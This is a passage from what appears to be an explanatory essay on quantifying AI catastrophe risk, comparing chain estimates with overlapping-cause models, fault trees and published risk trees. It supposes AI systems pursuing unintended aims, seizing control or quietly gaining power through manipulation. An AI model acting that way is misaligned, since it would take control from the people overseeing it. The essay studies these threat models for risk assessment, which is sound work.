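| Two | 51% |
| Three | 30% |
| All four | 0% |

Each partner is enough to complete a set with A, but removing one partner lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points because most people who had that partner also had another. Removing A would prevent every case. A misaligned AI system that could exploit any of several weaknesses in society would resemble A, and repairing one weakness would achieve little until people had repaired most of the others.

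### What data can show about the sets

Epidemiologists can't see which set of causes produced a particular cancer, but they can sometimes prove that two exposures belong to the same set. In *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, VanderWeele and Robins (2008) showed that they do if the risk with both exposures is higher than the two single-exposure risks added together, even if the exposures are sometimes protective.

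Everyone who would get the disease with both exposures belongs to at least one of three groups: people who would get it with only the first exposure, people who would get it with only the second, and people who wouldn't get it with either alone. The first two groups' shares of the population can't exceed the corresponding single-exposure risks. If the risk with both exposures exceeds the sum of those risks, at least one person must be in the third group and need both exposures to get the disease.

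VanderWeele and Knol give figures from a study of smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.95% for people who only smoked, 0.67% for people exposed only to asbestos, and 4.5% for people with both exposures. The two single risks add up to 1.62%, so at least 2.88% of people would get lung cancer from both exposures together but not from either alone. This calculation assumes that the exposures explain the differences between the groups, so it could be wrong if smokers also differed from non-smokers in some other way that affects cancer.

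Failing the test does not show that synergy is absent. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one of whom falls ill with either exposure while the other needs both. With either exposure alone, one of the two falls ill, and with both exposures, both do. But the same would happen without synergy if one person responded only to the first exposure and the other only to the second.

There are usually too many possible sets for epidemiologists to distinguish using the data. With two exposures, they can measure four risks, one for each combination. But Lin and Lee (2017) explain in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* that the model allows nine kinds of set for these exposures, since the absence of an exposure can also be a component.

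Even perfect knowledge of the outcomes may not reveal which combinations of causes produce them. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) gives an example with three factors, A, B and C. A person falls ill if exactly one of B and C is present, or if all three factors are. When all three are present, we can attribute the illness to a set containing A and B or to one containing A and C. Both explanations correctly predict illness for all eight combinations of the factors, so no experiment on those factors could decide between them. Similarly, people who draw different diagrams of the causes of an AI catastrophe may agree about everything that would happen.

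### Synergy without dependence

Critics who say that the causes of an AI catastrophe interact may mean that the causes have synergy or that they are dependent. An example that VanderWeele and Knol take from earlier work on cancer shows why the difference matters. A disease develops only if two independent stages occur, each with a 1% probability. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and another raises that of the second to 5%. Neither exposure affects the other's stage.

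| Exposures | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| First only | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Second only | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Both | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

The risk with both exposures is 0.10%, more than the 0.07% sum of the single risks, so the exposures have synergy. But the stages are independent, so multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives the exact risk.

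Any chain has this kind of interaction, because each step matters only if the others also happen. Multiplying the steps' probabilities already accounts for it, so synergy does not by itself show that a chain estimate is too low.

### When two sets are complete at once

Sometimes one person completes two sufficient sets of causes. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) call this "redundancy" and show that it is more common when the sets share a component.

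Suppose either of two sets of components is enough to cause a disease. The first set is E and U, and the second is V and W. Everyone has E, while U, V and W each occur independently in 40% of people. Both sets are complete in the 6.4% of people who have U, V and W. If the second set is U and V instead, both sets are complete in 16% of people, because anyone with U and V has every component of both sets.

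The other set has a probability of 16% whether or not it shares U with the first, but the total risk is 49.6% when the sets share nothing and 40% when they share U. Sharing U lowers the total because everyone who completes the set of U and V would have fallen ill through E and U anyway. Adding a route to an estimate therefore raises the total risk by less when the new route depends on conditions that an existing route also needs, and may not raise it at all.

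Redundancy also hides causes from researchers. Gatto and Campbell imagine 100 people with a gene deletion and 100 otherwise identical people without it. In their example, liver cancer has two sufficient sets of causes. One includes the deletion and aflatoxin, a mould poison, and the other includes hepatitis C and alcohol. Over 12 years, five people with the deletion and three without it get cancer, so the deletion seems to multiply the risk by 1.7.

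Three of the five people got cancer through the deletion. But one of them later completed the hepatitis set too, so they would have had cancer by the end of the study even without the deletion. Comparing each person with their counterpart at the moment the cancer began would have given a ratio of 2.5. The study therefore understated the deletion's effect, even though it was unbiased and the two groups were perfectly matched.

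Someone looking for the causes of liver cancer should use 2.5, but someone who wants to know how many people would be free of cancer after 12 years should use 1.7. Estimates of AI risk usually have a deadline too. Closing one route prevents a catastrophe by that deadline only if no other route would have led to one in time.

### From diseases to an AI catastrophe

The structure of Rothman's model carries over to AI. An estimator can list several sufficient sets, mark the components they share, and use the chain rule to find the probability of each set. The total is the probability that at least one set is complete, with overlapping cases counted once. None of these steps requires the event to have happened before, and Mackie himself was writing about the cause of a single fire.

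The experts in Mackie's example investigate a fire that has already happened, so they can trace its course through the house and check that nobody had knocked over an oil stove. Epidemiologists can compare large groups of people who differ in what they smoke or where they work. Neither method is available for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened and there is no group of comparable worlds, some with reckless companies and some without, in which to count how often one occurs.

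A forecaster could estimate the three risks that VanderWeele and Robins' test requires: the risk of catastrophe with strong competition but good alignment methods, with weak competition but poor alignment methods, and with both strong competition and poor methods. If the estimates passed the test, they would show that the forecaster believes in synergy between the two dangers, but not that the synergy exists.

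Treating each AI company or each accident as a separate patient is not a reliable way to get real frequencies, because VanderWeele and Richardson's theory assumes that what happens to one individual does not depend on the exposures of others. This assumption fails in vaccine trials, where vaccinating some people protects their neighbours, and it would fail badly for companies that copy and race each other. Small accidents may also involve different partner causes from a catastrophe, so a cause that seems weak in the records of small accidents could be strong in a catastrophe.

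The model has limits even for diseases. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, considers it more important for clarifying concepts than for drawing conclusions from data, because several mechanisms can fit the same effect. Pearce and Greenland add that researchers can rarely identify who would respond to which exposures, so the approach is of little use for predicting individual cases. The same limit applies to predicting an AI catastrophe, which is an individual case.

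The gap is widest for the routes that nobody has thought of. In the smoking example, one person in a thousand gets lung cancer without smoking or asbestos. Epidemiologists can measure that background risk by counting cases, even if they don't know what caused them. An estimate of AI risk needs a similar figure for the routes missing from its list, but there are no past cases to count.

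## One set of numbers computed as a chain and as overlapping causes

We can compare the chain with the causal pies by applying both to the same numbers in a small example. The probabilities only illustrate how the calculations behave and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

| Component | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | Companies deploy capable AI systems widely | 80% |
| M | The systems pursue aims their makers did not intend | 40% |
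| R | A group of people uses AI to try to seize power | 20% |
| F | Society's response to the danger fails | 30% |

The catastrophe happens if C, M and F all occur (the misalignment route) or if C, R and F all occur (the power-grab route). We assume it can't happen in any other way.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar overlap between misaligned AI and human misuse. It treats them as different pathways, but both depend on how capable the systems are, what they have access to and how weak the safeguards are. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they warn that the pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor independent.

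### Two routes with independent components

Suppose first that the four components are independent. The misalignment route has a probability of 80% × 40% × 30%, or 9.6%. A chain estimate of that route alone would give the same figure. The power-grab route has a probability of 80% × 20% × 30%, or 4.8%.

Adding the two probabilities gives 14.4%, but this double-counts the cases in which all four components occur together. Those cases have a probability of 1.9%, and subtracting it once leaves 12.5%.

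We can also get this result by factoring out what the routes share. Both need C and F, so a catastrophe happens when C and F occur along with at least one of M and R:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(F) × P(M or R)

The probability that neither M nor R occurs is 60% × 80%, or 48%, so the probability of at least one is 52%. Multiplying 80% by 30% by 52% gives 12.5% again. This version is easier to use with many routes because it has no overlaps to track.

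Treating the two routes as independent still overstates the chance of catastrophe, because they share two components. Their chances of not happening are 90.4% and 95.2%, which multiply to 86.1%, leaving a 13.9% chance of catastrophe. This calculation assumes that both routes are complete only 0.5% of the time, but because of the shared components, both are complete about four times as often.

Engineers meet the same problem in fault trees, where one faulty part can belong to several combinations of failures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, describe a pipeline with three pressure transmitters, at least two of which must work. Any two failures disable the protection, so each transmitter belongs to two failure sets. Treating such sets as independent overstates the chance of failure, and engineers accept the result as a cautious approximation. In a worked case from PTC's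 software manual *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, the answers fall in the same order as here, with 21% from adding the sets' probabilities, 19.6% from treating the sets as independent, and 18.55% from the exact calculation.

Some shared components affect the total more than others. Suppose the response to misaligned AI and the response to a power grab were separate events, each with an independent 30% chance of failing. The routes would then share only C, and the total would be 13.8%, almost the same as if they shared nothing. Sharing C makes little difference because C is present in most cases anyway. Most of the fall to 12.5% comes from sharing F, so an estimator needs to decide whether one failure of government would leave people exposed to both dangers.

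### Weak institutions as a common cause

The components of a real catastrophe would probably depend on one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping that malware escape detection.

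Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions are weak (W). Weak institutions make misalignment, a power grab and a failed response more likely, but the average probability of each component stays the same as before. C is 80% in both cases.

| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| R | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| F | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Misalignment route | 24% | 1.6% | 12.8% |
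| Power-grab route | 12% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| At least one route | 28.8% | 2.2% | 15.5% |

We multiply within each column, where the components are independent, then average the two columns. With weak institutions, for instance, the probability of at least one of M and R is 72%, so the column's product is 80% × 50% × 72% = 28.8%.

The misalignment route rises from 9.6% to 12.8% because M is now evidence of weak institutions. If M has occurred, the chance that institutions are weak is 75%, so the chance that the response fails is 40% instead of 30%. An estimator who entered 40% for F in the original chain would get the correct 12.8% without mentioning institutions.

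Multiplying the average probabilities for the misalignment route gives 9.6%, but the total risk is 15.5%. Correcting the conditional probabilities adds 3.2 percentage points, and then including power grabs adds another 2.7. If we include power grabs first, they add 2.9 points and the correction adds 3.0. There is no single right way to divide the gap between the two mistakes, but each accounts for roughly half of it.

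The engineers' cautious approximation still gives 13.9%, now below the true figure, because it multiplies the average probabilities and treats the routes as independent. It never understates the risk when the components are independent, but it can when they make one another more likely. Including the dependence in each route's probability first raises the result to 18.4%, which is too high again.

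A common cause also reduces the number of estimates needed to represent dependence. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45, so nobody can estimate every connection separately. W links M, R and F with four extra numbers. But those numbers are guesses too, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such additions can add enough uncertainty to defeat their purpose.

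### When misbehaviour improves the response

Misalignment could instead make a failed response less likely, if people prepare when misbehaviour is frequent and grow complacent when it is rare, as in Carlsmith's corrective feedback loop.

Suppose the two situations are equally likely. In the first, M is 60% and F is 10%. In the second, M is 20% and F is 50%. R is 20% in both. The components' averages are again the same as at the start, but the misalignment route now has a probability of 6.4%, and the total risk is 9.9%. Most of the risk comes from the second situation, where people are complacent and the risk is 14.4%. In the first, where systems misbehave more, it is 5.4%.

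| | Independent components | Weak institutions | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment route | 9.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Power-grab route | 4.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Both routes complete | 1.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| **At least one route** | **12.5%** | **15.5%** | **9.9%** |
| Treating the routes as independent | 13.9% | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| Adding the routes | 14.4% | 19.2% | 11.2% |

A chain estimate that used the averages and ignored power grabs would still give 9.6%, close to the correct 9.9%, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The estimate overstates the risk from misalignment and leaves out the risk from power grabs.

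Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. As with Carlsmith's chain, such an estimate is a lower bound only if its probabilities are right. If R were 10% in this example, the total risk would be 8.2%, and the single-route estimate of 9.6% would be too high.

### Opposite effects on AND and OR

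If each event keeps its own probability, positive dependence raises the probability that all of them happen and lowers the probability that at least one does. For two events, this follows from the way we count them:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

When dependence raises the probability that both problems occur, it lowers the probability that at least one occurs by the same amount. Weak institutions, for example, raise the chance that M and R both occur from 8% to 10%, and lower the chance of at least one from 52% to 50%. The chance of neither therefore rises from 48% to 50%.

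Huseby and Dahl, in lecture notes from the University of Oslo, prove the rule for any number of events. When a machine's parts are positively dependent, assuming independence understates its reliability if it needs all of them to work and overstates it if it needs only one. The proof requires a condition called association. Roughly, any two quantities that never fall as more of the events happen must have a covariance of zero or more.

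Checking the events in pairs is not enough to show that they are independent as a group. Suppose there are four equally likely cases: only A and B happen, only A and C happen, only B and C happen, or nothing happens. Each event has a probability of 50%, and every pair is independent. But all three events never happen together, whereas full independence would give that outcome a probability of 12.5%.

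Weak institutions have two opposing effects on the total risk. They make it slightly less likely that at least one of M and R occurs, but when one does, they raise the probability of a failed response from 30% to 39%. The second effect is much larger, so the total goes up. If weak institutions affected only M and R and left F at 30%, the total would fall from 12.5% to 12.0%. An estimate that ignores a common cause of two dangers can therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether the catastrophe needs both dangers or only one of them.

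The rule also explains why shared components lower the total. Huseby and Dahl show that sets built from independent components are associated, so overlapping routes tend to be complete together. A 9.6% route and a 4.8% route give a total of 13.9% if they are independent, but 12.5% if they share C and F.

Adding a route never lowers the total, because any catastrophe that would have happened without it still counts. A 9.6% route and a 4.8% route could give any total from 9.6% to 14.4%, depending on how much they overlap.

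The difference becomes large when someone lists many routes to catastrophe. Such a list is much less alarming if one good response would stop all of them. Ten independent routes at 4.8% each give a total of 39%. If all ten need C and F, and each also needs its own independent component with a probability of 20%, the total is only 21%. Adding more routes of this kind could never raise the total above 24%, the probability of C and F together.

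### What removing each component would achieve

In the version with weak institutions, the total risk is 15.5%. Each component's attributable fraction is the share of that risk that disappears when we remove the component.

| Component removed | Remaining risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| C, wide deployment | 0% | 100% |
| F, failed response | 0% | 100% |
| M, misalignment | 6.4% | 59% |
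| R, power grab | 12.8% | 18% |

C and F each have a fraction of 100% because both routes need them. Removing either misalignment or power grabs still leaves the other route.

These fractions depend on how the components are connected. The fraction for power grabs is 23% if the components are independent, 18% with weak institutions, and 35% if misbehaviour improves the response. Someone who estimated every component's probability correctly could still be wrong by a factor of two about how much preventing power grabs would help.

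The fractions for M and R add up to 76%, although removing both would remove all the risk. In the other 24% of catastrophes both are present, so preventing only one would not have stopped them. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) discusses a measure that deals with this by removing factors in order. Preventing power grabs lowers the risk by 2.7 points if misalignment remains, but by 6.4 points if misalignment is already solved. Work on a smaller danger can therefore look unimportant now and become more valuable once the larger one is gone.

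A large attributable fraction does not by itself make something a priority. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) notes that a broadly defined cause can have a large fraction without being very informative. For example, being over 15 could account for 100% of breast cancer. C is a little like this, because almost any AI catastrophe needs capable systems in wide use, but so do most of the benefits of AI.

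Reducing a component's probability is often more realistic than eliminating the component. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the Birnbaum measure, which is the difference between the risk when a component is certain and the risk when it is impossible. With independent components, this is 42 percentage points for F, 19 for M, 16 for C and 14 for R. Lowering the chance of a failed response from 30% to 29% would reduce the total risk by 0.42 points, while lowering the chance of wide deployment from 80% to 79% would reduce it by 0.16. The effects differ, even though the two components have the same attributable fraction, because one point is a much larger share of 30% than of 80%.

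This favours work on the response, at least in the example. With weak institutions as the common cause, halving F in both situations would halve the total risk, to 7.8%. Alignment work alone would have to prevent 85% of misalignment to achieve the same reduction. A better response also helps when nobody knows which danger will arrive first. However, halving the chance of a failed response might be far harder than halving the chance of misalignment.

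The 100% for F also depends on the list of routes being complete. If catastrophes too fast for any response added another 3 points of risk, the attributable fraction of F would be 84%. Someone who draws every route through the same safeguard will conclude that the safeguard is essential because they assumed it was when they drew the routes.

Levine mainly objects that the calculation removes a cause while keeping everything else the same. Diet, surgery and gene therapy can all reduce obesity, but they would not all have the same effect on deaths. Similarly, suppose a new training method makes AI systems do exactly what their users want. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system can accurately follow a harmful human purpose, so the method might remove misalignment but make power grabs easier. If it doubled the probability of R in both situations, the total risk would fall only to 12.8%,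 an 18% reduction instead of the 59% in the table.

An improvement can also reduce the risk by more than expected from a list of components. Weak institutions belong to neither sufficient set, but if they cause the other problems, strengthening them would cut the risk from 15.5% to 2.2%, a fall of 86%. Ferguson and colleagues explain that standard calculations typically ignore such indirect effects, in which removing one factor makes others less common.

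Strengthening institutions would also change the value of alignment work. Misalignment has an attributable fraction of 58% when institutions are weak and 64% when they are strong. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) shows how to combine such figures into an overall fraction. Here 93% of catastrophes happen with weak institutions, so the overall fraction of 59% is close to the 58% for weak institutions. Once institutions were strong, solving alignment would remove a slightly larger share of the remaining risk, but only 1.4 percentage points.

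### When one route pre-empts another

Both routes can be open in the same world, and one pre-empts the other if it causes the catastrophe first. A misaligned system that took permanent control would leave no opportunity for a later coup, and a group that seized power might shut down the system that would otherwise have taken over.

With weak institutions as the common cause, the total risk of 15.5% divides as follows:

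| Components present with C and F | Probability | Share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| M but not R | 9.1% | 59% |
| R but not M | 2.7% | 18% |
| Both M and R | 3.7% | 24% |

When misaligned AI and a power grab are both present, whichever acts first causes the catastrophe. Misaligned AI would cause 82% of all catastrophes if it always acted first, and 59% if the power grab always did. Preventing misalignment would reduce the total risk by 59% in either case, because the power grab would still succeed in the cases where both would have been present.

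So someone can be right that misaligned AI is the most likely cause of four catastrophes out of five and still overestimate what solving alignment would achieve. Suzuki (2025) explains in *Unraveling Causality* that we generally can't tell from outcome data how many cases a factor caused. The attributable fraction gives only a lower limit on that number.

Sometimes both routes are completed at the same moment, because the last component to arrive is one they share. Gatto and Campbell call this over-determination and distinguish it from pre-emption. Suppose the same emergency powers hold back both misaligned systems and would-be dictators. If a court then strikes those powers down, its ruling completes both routes at once. If the court had done so years earlier, before either danger appeared, the catastrophe would instead have come from whichever danger appeared first.

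Pre-emption also affects how we should combine people's estimates. Suppose we ask a forecaster how likely misaligned AI is to be the actual cause of a catastrophe, and then ask the same about a power grab. Adding the answers is correct, because a catastrophe with one actual cause can't count towards both. If each danger comes first in half of the cases where both are present, the answers are 11.0% and 4.6%, which add up to 15.5% before rounding. But if we ask how likely each route is to be complete, whether or not the other is, the answers are 12.8% and 6.4%. Adding these gives 19.2%, which counts the cases where both routes are complete twice. If a survey asks only for "the risk from misaligned AI" and "the risk from misuse", we can't tell which question its respondents were answering.

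## Published AI risk models with several routes to catastrophe

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, an early model with several routes, Barrett and Baum (2016) cover a single kind of disaster, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, its successors become far more intelligent than humans, and one of them uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. The model is a fault tree, where an event above an AND gate needs everything below it, while an event above an OR gate needs only one of those things.

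At the top of the tree, AND gates join six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe: such self-improvement is possible, someone builds a seed AI, attempts to contain it fail, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. With only these conditions, the tree would be a chain like Carlsmith's.

The OR gates come lower down in the tree. For example, the seed AI could be a new design or a simulated human brain. The brain simulation has its own AND gate, because engineers would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital copy and run it. The tree has many ways to meet a condition, but every route passes through the same six conditions, so it leaves out catastrophes in which people use a less powerful AI as a weapon.

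The choice of gate can affect the result more than the probabilities do. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay the same as it improves. If any one measure is enough for safety, overall failure happens only when all four fail, so the model needs an AND gate. If safety requires all four, one failure is enough, so the model needs an OR gate. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum did not know which gate was right, so they drew one marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

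AND and OR gates are also easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people fail to contain the finished superintelligence, then restate the condition with *and*. Only *and* fits their model, because either barrier alone would prevent the disaster.

The model represents shared causes with influence diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects the probability of another. A board that reviews risky research has arrows to every kind of seed AI project, so it is a common cause of several branches. Timing is also a common cause. Barrett and Baum expect an early seed AI to improve itself more slowly, which makes it easier to contain, but to leave people less time to work out safe goals. Early timing therefore makes one of the six conditions less likely and another more likely, so treating the two as independent would make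 the product too high. Barrett and Baum give no total because they thought the probabilities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

### Carlsmith's chain in an influence diagram

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), by Lonnie Chrisman and colleagues, describes a model that produces numerical results. The model is an influence diagram with about 150 parts, which anyone can open and change in a web browser. It is part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which aims to compare conflicting models of AI risk the way one would compare the views of experts who disagree.

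Users enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps or choose those of his reviewers, and the model multiplies them. The median risk for the reviewers is 9.15%. Users then judge how much risk more general considerations imply, for example that humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, or that past predictions of doom have often been wrong. The final answer is a weighted average of the six-step estimate and the estimates based on these considerations.

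An average of this kind does not combine the risks from different routes. If the chain gives 5%, the general considerations give 1%, and the user trusts the chain three times as much, the answer is 4%, which is lower than the chain's estimate alone. Including another route to catastrophe could not lower the total risk. The model therefore includes catastrophes outside the chain only if users allow for them when they judge the general considerations.

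Users can also enter how unsure they are of each step. As in Froolow's simulation, this lowers the median risk but barely changes the mean. With Carlsmith's figures, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%. Chrisman and colleagues point out that in a model where people survive only if six things go right, the same uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival instead. Being less sure of the steps can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the median is a poor guide to the risk.

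The model treats the six figures as independent. Chrisman and colleagues accept that the figures are probably correlated, but users can't enter those correlations. The model therefore can't represent the general pessimism or optimism that made the average estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers 10.6% instead of 5.6%.

A workshop on Carlsmith's model found that single steps combine very different situations. Some developers may manage alignment even if it is hard, so anyone estimating the chance of a trillion-dollar failure has to average over worlds where aligned systems help with defence, worlds where earlier accidents have provoked a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appears without warning. Participants also thought that the trillion dollars of damage required by Carlsmith's fourth step was an odd requirement for some takeovers. An AI might skip that step by gaining power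 quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, or because people legitimately handed it over.

### One chain for each project

An argument on LessWrong treats each project to build AGI as a separate route to catastrophe. For a single project, the writer estimates a 35% chance that the system is goal-directed enough to have reason to take over if misaligned. Given that, the writer estimates a 25% chance that its developers fail to align it, then a 75% chance that it gets access to the outside world, and then an 80% chance that it is powerful enough to succeed. Multiplying these gives a 5.25% risk from one project. The writer puts the overall risk at about 25%, because people will probably build many such systems and any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

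If the projects were independent and equally risky, the total risk would be 23.6% with five projects and 27.6% with six, so five or six would be enough to reach the writer's figure. The writer expects far more projects, but also expects their outcomes to be closely correlated and the risk to fall as people get better at alignment.

The table shows how each of these expectations changes the total. In the version with shared difficulty, there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, in which case every project has a 40% risk. Otherwise alignment is easy, and every project has a risk of about 1.4%. In the version with falling risk, the projects are independent, and each has four-fifths of the risk of the one before.

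| Number of projects | Independent, equal risk | Shared difficulty | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 28% | 17% | 18% |
| 20 | 66% | 32% | 23% |

Shared difficulty lowers the total risk, because positive dependence between events lowers the chance that at least one of them happens. It now takes 13 projects for the total to reach 25%. Each success also lowers the estimated risk of the next project, even if nobody has improved anything. If the first project goes well, the chance that alignment is hard drops from 10% to about 6%, and the next project's risk drops from 5.25% to 3.8%. If the risk instead falls by a fifth with each project, the total never exceeds 23.4%, however many projects there are.

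The writer's estimate of the whole risk is almost five times as high as the 5.25%. Carlsmith's 5% does not need the same correction, because in his fourth step he estimates the chance that any systems in use cause a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, so his chain already covers every project.

### Harms that accumulate

The routes described so far each end in a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that lesser harms could also build up until society is too fragile to survive a shock. In a scenario set in 2040, AI has filled public debate with fake content, spread surveillance, eliminated nearly 40% of jobs and made financial markets unstable. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. The markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments, too busy with their own crises to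 cooperate, drift into war.

Describing this sequence as a chain would make every harm on the list necessary. Kasirzadeh argues that the total damage matters, so one harm can stand in for another. Suppose there are five harms, each with an independent 30% chance of becoming severe, and society can withstand any two of them but not three. A chain that requires all five gives a 0.24% chance of collapse, and one that follows three particular harms gives 2.7%. The actual chance is 16%, because any of the ten possible sets of three harms is sufficient. Adding the probabilities of those sets would give 27%, which is too high because the sets overlap.

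The chance of collapse is higher still when the harms share a cause. Suppose it is equally likely that all five have a 50% chance of occurring or that all five have a 10% chance. Each harm still has a 30% chance on average, but the chance of collapse rises to 25%. Kasirzadeh also describes feedback, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. A list of yes/no events can't easily represent this, because the same harm can keep growing. Similarly, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction as a linear risk, suited to traditional methods, but recommends methods that study whole systems for risks that arise through feedback and cascades.

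Kasirzadeh gives no probability for accumulated harm. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent, since societies have collapsed before without ending civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies depend on each other far more, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That interdependence explains why a collapse might be worldwide, but not why nobody could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki think that saying a failure can spread is a much more modest claim than saying humanity could never recover. Carlsmith's chain covers only power-seeking AI, so it does leave out accumulated harm, but how much risk this omits is unknown.

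### The AI Safety Camp tree

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published an online tree that divides the future into separate kinds of world. Users give each kind a probability and estimate the risk of catastrophe within it. They can also change the deadline, or replace existential catastrophe with another event, such as the release of a biological weapon. Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate* that the team wanted a structure that people with very different views could share, so it used only divisions that hold as a matter of logic.

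The tree branches four times:

- AI either makes the catastrophe more likely or doesn't.
- If it does, most of the danger comes either from one AI or from several.
- If it comes from one AI, that system either has an internal model of the catastrophe or doesn't. A simple missile detector that controls a country's nuclear weapons would have none.
- If it has such a model, it either expects its actions to cause the catastrophe or doesn't.

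The four divisions produce five kinds of world. The total risk is the average of the risks in these worlds, weighted by each world's probability. In the invented example below, the divisions have probabilities of 80% for AI adding to the danger, 50% for a single AI, 75% for an internal model and 50% for expecting the catastrophe.

| Kind of world | Probability | Risk within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
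| AI does not add to the danger | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Several AIs | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| One AI, no internal model | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| One AI that expects the catastrophe | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| One AI that does not expect it | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **14.2%** |

The team describes the branches as independent and mutually exclusive. In probability theory they can't be both, unless one of them is impossible, because learning that we are in one kind of world rules out the others. The calculation only needs the branches to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility, so that it counts nothing twice and leaves no route out.

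The tree also avoids the arithmetic behind the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a total of 50%, however many branches the tree has, because the total is a weighted average of the risks in the different worlds. An estimator who is reluctant to give extreme probabilities will still be wrong, but adding branches doesn't push the total towards 0%, as adding steps to a chain does, or towards 100%, as adding routes to a list does.

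The site shows how much changing each entry would change the total, and which entries explain the difference between two people's estimates. Herrington describes a case in which one person puts the risk from several AIs at 10% and another puts it at 15%. Adopting the higher figure would raise the first person's total by 2.2 percentage points. That is 44% of the five-point difference, so the first person must think there is a 44% chance of being in a world with several AIs.

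Commenters objected to the choice of questions. One thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will advance, whether today's alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take the danger seriously. Another thought the most important question was whether countries would sign a strong treaty banning the technology. A member of the team replied that "AI" includes old-fashioned systems with no understanding of what they are doing, and that any shared structure will have parts that seem meaningless to some people and essential to others.

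An irrelevant question does not change the total risk. If the risk is the same with and without an internal model, separating the two cases makes no difference. Leaving out a relevant question does not remove a route to catastrophe, but users have to account for it in their heads. Suppose someone thinks a treaty has a 25% chance, and that the risk from an AI that expects the catastrophe would be 10% with a treaty and 50% without one. They might enter 40% for that AI, but the tree would not show the reasoning. A treaty would probably also lower the risk from several AIs, so it is a common factor in different branches. If countries signed one, the user would have to revise each branch by hand.

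The contributions can also overstate the benefit of removing a danger, because a single world can contain several dangers even though the worlds exclude one another. Suppose engineers could ensure that no AI ever expected its actions to cause a catastrophe. In the example, the worlds where an AI does expect this contribute 6 points of risk. If they instead became worlds where an AI could cause one by mistake, with the 20% risk in the table, the total would fall by only 3 points.

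Building the tree did help the team find a route they had neglected. When they tried to divide the possibilities, they noticed they had assumed that dangerous AIs would want the catastrophe. They came to think it considerably more likely that a powerful, otherwise aligned AI would cause one by mistake. Herrington compares such an AI to humans, who can reach the moon but still change their own planet's climate.

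Users who are unsure of an entry can give a range. The site either combines all the lowest values to get the bottom of the overall range and all the highest to get the top, or repeatedly draws a value for each entry independently. Suppose several AIs could contribute 2 to 6 points, and an AI that expects the catastrophe could contribute 3 to 9. Their sum ranges from 5 to 15 with the first method, but only from about 6.4 to 13.6 if the errors are independent. Someone who is too optimistic about one contribution is probably too optimistic about the other, so the right range lies between these two.

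The tree has no total of its own. It comes with sets of figures for well-known people, but an AI guessed these from their public statements, and the people have not endorsed them.

One participant complained that the project had neglected the environment in which AI operates. An earlier version of the tree had about a dozen entries on what an AI could do but only two on its surroundings: favourable human policy and continued capacity to develop AI. The participant thought both were arguably certain already and therefore useless for estimating risk. They argued that the danger comes from the combination of an AI and a society that can't correct the damage, so a model that covers only the AI leaves out most of the risk.

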